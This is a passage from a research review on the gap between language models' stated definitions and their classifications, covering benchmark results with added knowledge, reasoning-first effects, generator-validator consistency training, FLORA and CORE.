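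Eight models answered each question first with no added statements, then with three statements of the relevant knowledge, and then with further statements about how that knowledge applies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | One rule: question alone | One rule: knowledge added | Competing rules: question alone | Competing rules: knowledge added | Competing rules: knowledge and application added |
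|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3 | 98.7 | 81.8 | 89.5 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.9 | 94.9 | 68.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1 | 91.0 | 60.3 | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| K-EXAONE | 50.0 | 92.3 | 45.5 | 75.6 | 87.1 |
| A.X K1 | 56.4 | 84.6 | 37.3 | 64.6 | 79.9 |
| Solar Open | 41.0 | 83.3 | 28.2 | 62.7 | 77.0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.6 | 47.4 | 23.4 | 36.8 | 50.7 |

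With the knowledge supplied, every model except Aya scored 83 to 100% when one rule applied and 63 to 94% when rules competed. Adding the application statements raised scores by 3 to 15 percentage points on the harder questions. Aya was the only model without a reasoning mode, though every model was prompted to reason step by step. About 16% of Aya's responses contained no readable answer.

Much of the gain from added knowledge probably comes from cases where the model could not have stated the criteria itself, so it is weak evidence about the mismatch. A smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues is more relevant. They used GPT-5.4 to read the reasoning behind wrong answers to existing exam questions and identify the main fault. They then gave K-EXAONE and Solar Open the correct knowledge for 702 questions. The two models corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors that came from misremembering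 a fact. Where they had stated the right rule but misjudged its scope, conditions or exceptions, they corrected 75.9% and 78.9%.

The memorised-text account does not predict such a large benefit from repeating a rule the model had already written. But both models sampled their answers with some randomness, and we don't know how many errors would have disappeared on a second attempt with nothing added.

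Misjudging the scope of a correctly stated rule was also the most common fault on the new questions. The three Korean models, K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open, gave 514 wrong answers when given only the question, and GPT-5.4 attributed 288 of these (56%) to this fault. All three models had reasoned before answering. On the harder fire-debris question, A.X K1 described the methods correctly and identified the charcoal, but chose the headspace method because the vapour had collected above the sample. Given definitions of all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction. It chose adsorption only when told that the method depends on how the residue is captured, not where, and that capture on charcoal counts as adsorption even if a solvent is used later.

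That last statement almost gives away the answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the application statements without seeing the questions, but it worked from the same list of rules that GPT-5.5 had used to write the questions. The statements may therefore have given the model a more exact criterion instead of helping it apply one it already had, since a definition can be marked fully correct and still be too vague to settle a hard case.

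The scores in the table don't estimate ordinary error rates, because Kim and colleagues started mostly from questions that Korean models had missed and kept only those that GPT-5-nano answered wrongly. They could compare the two levels directly for only 30 of the original questions. Seven of the eight models did worse when rules competed, but the difference was statistically significant only for A.X K1. A faulty answer key probably explains few of the errors, since GPT-6.1 Sol's answers matched the key on 97.9% of questions when it had all the added statements. However, this evidence is weaker because models from the same company wrote the questions.

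### Writing the criteria before the label

Writing the criteria first can help for the same reason that writing Anya's birth month did: the model can then read them from the text instead of having to retrieve and apply them in one pass. The label then depends partly on the quality of that text:

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose the written criteria are right with probability q = 0.94, labels that follow right criteria have accuracy a = 0.85, and labels that follow wrong criteria have accuracy b = 0.5. The model would then label about 83% of examples correctly. That would be an improvement if its immediate answers were 72.5% correct, but worse if they were 90% correct.

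*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) reports a large benefit from reasoning first on an artificial task. The model had to classify an example by logistic regression, which means multiplying its features by given weights and adding up the results. When the prompt's worked examples stated the weights, the labels the model gave immediately were no better than guesses, but its written explanations gave the right class almost every time. When the model reasoned first, its labels became as accurate as its explanations, and the two nearly always had the same errors.

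The prompt included the criteria in both conditions, so lack of access to them can't explain why the immediate answers failed. The model evidently couldn't finish the calculation in one pass. A model with a single store of knowledge would have the same difficulty, so the benefit of explaining first is not evidence for separate representations.

The label could also improve because the model copies a verdict from its own explanation. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tested this by inserting written reasoning into a prompt and deleting parts of it. Removing the sentences that declared the answer made little or no difference to accuracy. Accuracy declined smoothly as the researchers cut more text from the end. If the model were only copying, accuracy should have dropped sharply when they cut the verdict. The useful information seems to be spread through the text,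 but the model may not be following the argument. The paper favours a simpler explanation, that words occurring near one another activate useful associations.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) used increasingly firm instructions to try to stop models from reasoning before they answered. Accuracy stayed near 85% on yes-or-no questions but fell by about 15 percentage points on open-ended ones. However, the models had done little explicit reasoning on the yes-or-no questions to begin with, and its rate fell only from 5.15% to 0.12%. Forcing an immediate answer by writing the start of the model's reply lowered accuracy by a further 9 points on yes-or-no questions and 39 points on open-ended ones. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar start to the reply.

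Explaining can also lower accuracy. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, four models classified photographs after seeing a few labelled examples. Their average accuracy was 93.8% when they gave only a label and about the same with a plain explanation. It fell to 90.1% when they had to state the criteria as formal logical axioms. Most of the decline came from Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average of the other three fell by less than one point.

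Qwen's axioms scored only 1.06 out of 5 for covering what was visible in the image, so its poor labels came with poor explanations, as we would expect from the formula. LLaMA 4 Scout was an exception. Its accuracy on textures rose from 76.4% to 86.1% with axioms, though this is probably a difference of seven images out of 72.

A model that already reasons before replying may gain little from another explanation. In *WordPolo* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 62% of 50 word-guessing puzzles normally and 48% when it had to explain each guess. The seven-puzzle difference could be chance, and the task wasn't classification.

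*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested InternVL3 on yes-or-no questions about images. The model sometimes wrote out its reasoning and sometimes skipped it. Its YES answers were wrong 13.1% of the time when it skipped the reasoning and 6.0% when it didn't. However, the study did not control which questions the model reasoned through, so the model may have skipped the reasoning on questions it was already more likely to get wrong.

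The study also suggests that explaining first may make a misplaced threshold harder to correct. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking settled on an answer while reasoning, before it reached the answer token, and the uncertainty in its final answer predicted errors no better than chance (AUC 0.492). If the margin no longer indicates which answers are doubtful, moving the threshold probably won't correct them.

Reasoning seems to reduce self-contradiction more than it reduces errors in applying a concept. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest incoherence score of the seven main models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, but still misclassified almost a quarter of the benchmark's examples.

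### Training a model to agree with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 but answered "7+8=15, True or False?" with "False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) calls the first question a generator query and the second a validator query. A model is consistent on such a pair if its verdict fits the answer it was trying to give.

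For arithmetic, Li and colleagues asked the generator for wrong answers as well as correct ones, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by calling everything true. If the model deliberately answers 7 + 8 with 16, the consistent verdict is "False". With both kinds of request, a model that always answers "True" scores 50%. Mancoridis and colleagues use an incoherence score based on the same idea.

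In tests from June 2023, average consistency was 79.1% for GPT-3.5, 75.8% for GPT-4 and 59.9% for Alpaca-30B. GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of trivia questions but only 52.0% of prompts where a task conflicted with an assigned persona. These models are long out of date, but the training method is still relevant.

Li and colleagues kept only the pairs in which Alpaca's answer and verdict agreed, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. Average consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1% after three rounds. The starting figure was above 59.9% because Alpaca could write out its reasoning on the arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, did not help.

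The method uses no correct labels, so any gain in accuracy has to come from the filtering. Suppose the generator is right with probability g and the validator with probability v, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, or if the answer is wrong and the validator mistakenly accepts it:

P(answer is right, given agreement) = gv / (gv + (1 − g)(1 − v))

If g is 0.7 and v is 0.75, 87.5% of the answers that pass the filter are right. If both are 0.4, only 31% are. Shared misconceptions make this worse because the errors are no longer independent. A model that treats any two words with the same vowel as a slant rhyme will write bad examples and approve them, and training on them will reinforce the mistake.

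Across the six tasks, Alpaca's answers improved by about 14 percentage points and its verdicts by 6.5, mostly in the first round. After that, consistency sometimes rose while accuracy fell. On arithmetic, consistency rose from 82.6% after the first round to 96.5% after the third, while verdict accuracy fell from 86.9% to 82.9%. In another task, the model had to change one number in a sum to reach a given total. Over the same rounds, its consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, but the share of correct answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%.

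All four accounts are consistent with training making a model's explanations and classifications agree more often, because training can change the model's notion of a concept, connect two notions or adjust the answer tokens. Accuracy on new concepts is better evidence for telling the accounts apart. If the model already computes the right answer, a little training on some concepts should correct its labels for others. If it has memorised definitions without learning to apply them, accuracy should improve only where training teaches it to apply them.

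### When several answers are right

Consistency is harder to define when a question has more than one right answer. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use the question "What's an example of a noble gas?". A good validator should accept each of the seven noble gases with a probability near 1. The generator can't do the same, because its probabilities for all possible answers must add up to 1. If it split the probability evenly among the gases, each would get about 14%. In practice it will give helium a higher probability than oganesson because people mention helium more often. Similarly, a model may rarely offer an obscure poem as an example of a sonnet, even though it would classify that poem correctly.

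To correct for this, the researchers compare how likely a model is to give an answer when someone asks for a right one and when someone asks for a wrong one. They imagine an agent that gives only answers it believes fit the request. If it thinks an answer is right with probability p, then

P(answer, when asked for a right one) = p × s

P(answer, when asked for a wrong one) = (1 − p) × t

Here s is how often the agent picks this answer when it believes the answer is right, and t is how often it picks it when it believes the answer is wrong. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

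ratio = p / (1 − p) × s / t

A common answer has a high s and a high t, so its frequency largely cancels out. In an invented example, a model gives helium 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something that isn't one, while the figures for oganesson are 0.1% and 0.001%. Both ratios are 100. If s equals t, the agent assigns each answer a probability of about 99% of being right.

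No one can measure s and t directly, and Rodriguez and colleagues assume that their ratio is close to 1. To rank the answers to a single question, it is enough for the ratio to be the same for every answer. The correction could still fail if a model is bad at giving wrong answers on request, which developers rarely train models to do. A second version uses the overall probability of the text instead of making this request.

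On questions about category members, the correction raised the AUC of Gemma 2 9B's generator from 66.9% to 81.2% without any training. This supports the view that some of the mismatch comes from the test, because the uncorrected score penalises uncommon answers. That penalty doesn't explain errors in ordinary yes-or-no classification, where the model judges one example instead of dividing probability among many possible answers.

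The FLORA training method raises the generator's corrected score for answers that the validator clearly prefers. It also uses some correct labels, so its gains don't come from agreement alone. On the category questions, FLORA raised Gemma's AUC to 92.5%, only slightly above the 91.6% from an earlier alignment method. For Qwen3.5-9B on instruction-following tasks, one version of FLORA raised the correlation between the generator's and validator's scores from 0.215 to 0.447 but lowered the generator's AUC from 69.3% to 66.0%.

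FLORA treats the validator as the more reliable side, and the researchers included only models whose validators ranked answers reasonably well. They measured how models rank a fixed set of answers and did not show that training improves the answers models normally give. When a model defines a concept correctly but misclassifies its examples, training would need to work in the opposite direction, using the definition to improve the classifications.

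### Training on the gap between definition and application

In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in mathematics. They gave GPT-4o exercises from a Chinese algebra textbook and, when it failed one because of a conceptual error, asked it to describe the concept. It usually did so correctly, though they report no exact count. In one case, it recited the rational root theorem but did not notice that the problem had swapped the numerator and denominator.

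They also created 1,110 quiz questions from the textbook's definitions. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74.3% correctly, but only 45.9% when it had to be right under all four orders of the answer options. The researchers attribute the drop to shallow pattern matching. However, a stricter requirement lowers any score, and independent errors would have reduced this one to about 30%. The model's sensitivity to the order of the options could also come from an output fault, such as a preference for the letter A.

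The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. The basic version used only the quiz questions. The second version added the definition to the prompt if every attempt failed. The model then made new attempts, which replaced some of the failed ones and received a bonus reward.

The third version also responds to complete failure. It trains the model without the definition to imitate the predictions it makes with the definition. At each token of an answer written with the definition in the prompt, a penalty measures how far the two sets of predictions differ:

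penalty = sum over tokens of KL(predictions with definition ‖ predictions without it)

KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they match. None of the models had the definition in their prompt during testing.

Before training, Qwen2-Math-7B solved 65 of the textbook's 140 multiple-choice exercises. It solved 71 after the basic version, 73 after the second and 78 after the third. If the model had been unable to apply the definitions at all, imitating its own predictions with a definition in the prompt should have added nothing to the basic training. The seven-exercise gain from the basic version to the third is therefore evidence against the memorised-text account, but it is small. The second version raised the average scores of three other models by only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on a set of mathematics benchmarks, and some individual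 scores fell.

Gao and colleagues also checked how the trained models reached their answers. They examined 19 exercises that the second and third versions both solved but the original model or the basic version did not. In 10 of them, both answers used the target concept correctly and showed no sign of guessing. The other nine were mixed. Since they read only the trained models' successful answers, we can't tell whether the original model used the concepts less often.

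### Why a remedy does not identify the cause

A remedy can work for a different reason than it seems to. Worked examples made Qwen3-0.6B much more accurate on logic problems, but mainly by shifting its threshold. KAPPA's corrections don't show that the unaltered model could use the verdict the probe found. Training is even harder to interpret because it changes the weights. If a model uses a definition to solve problems after CORE, training may have strengthened an existing connection or created a new one.

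A better control would replace the correct definition of a sonnet with an equally long one that requires fifteen lines. If the model then rejects ordinary sonnets and accepts fifteen-line poems, it is applying the definition it was given. If its accuracy rises as much as it does with the correct definition, the text is helping in some other way. Gao and colleagues included a similar control for training, in which they rewarded answers at random. Qwen2-Math-7B's benchmark scores barely changed, so the training procedure alone did not cause the improvement, but the model could have improved through extra practice at algebra rather than by learning to apply definitions.

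The experimenter could also record the logit margins before and after the remedy, for concepts left out of the training, to check whether the remedy improved the ranking of examples or only corrected the threshold.
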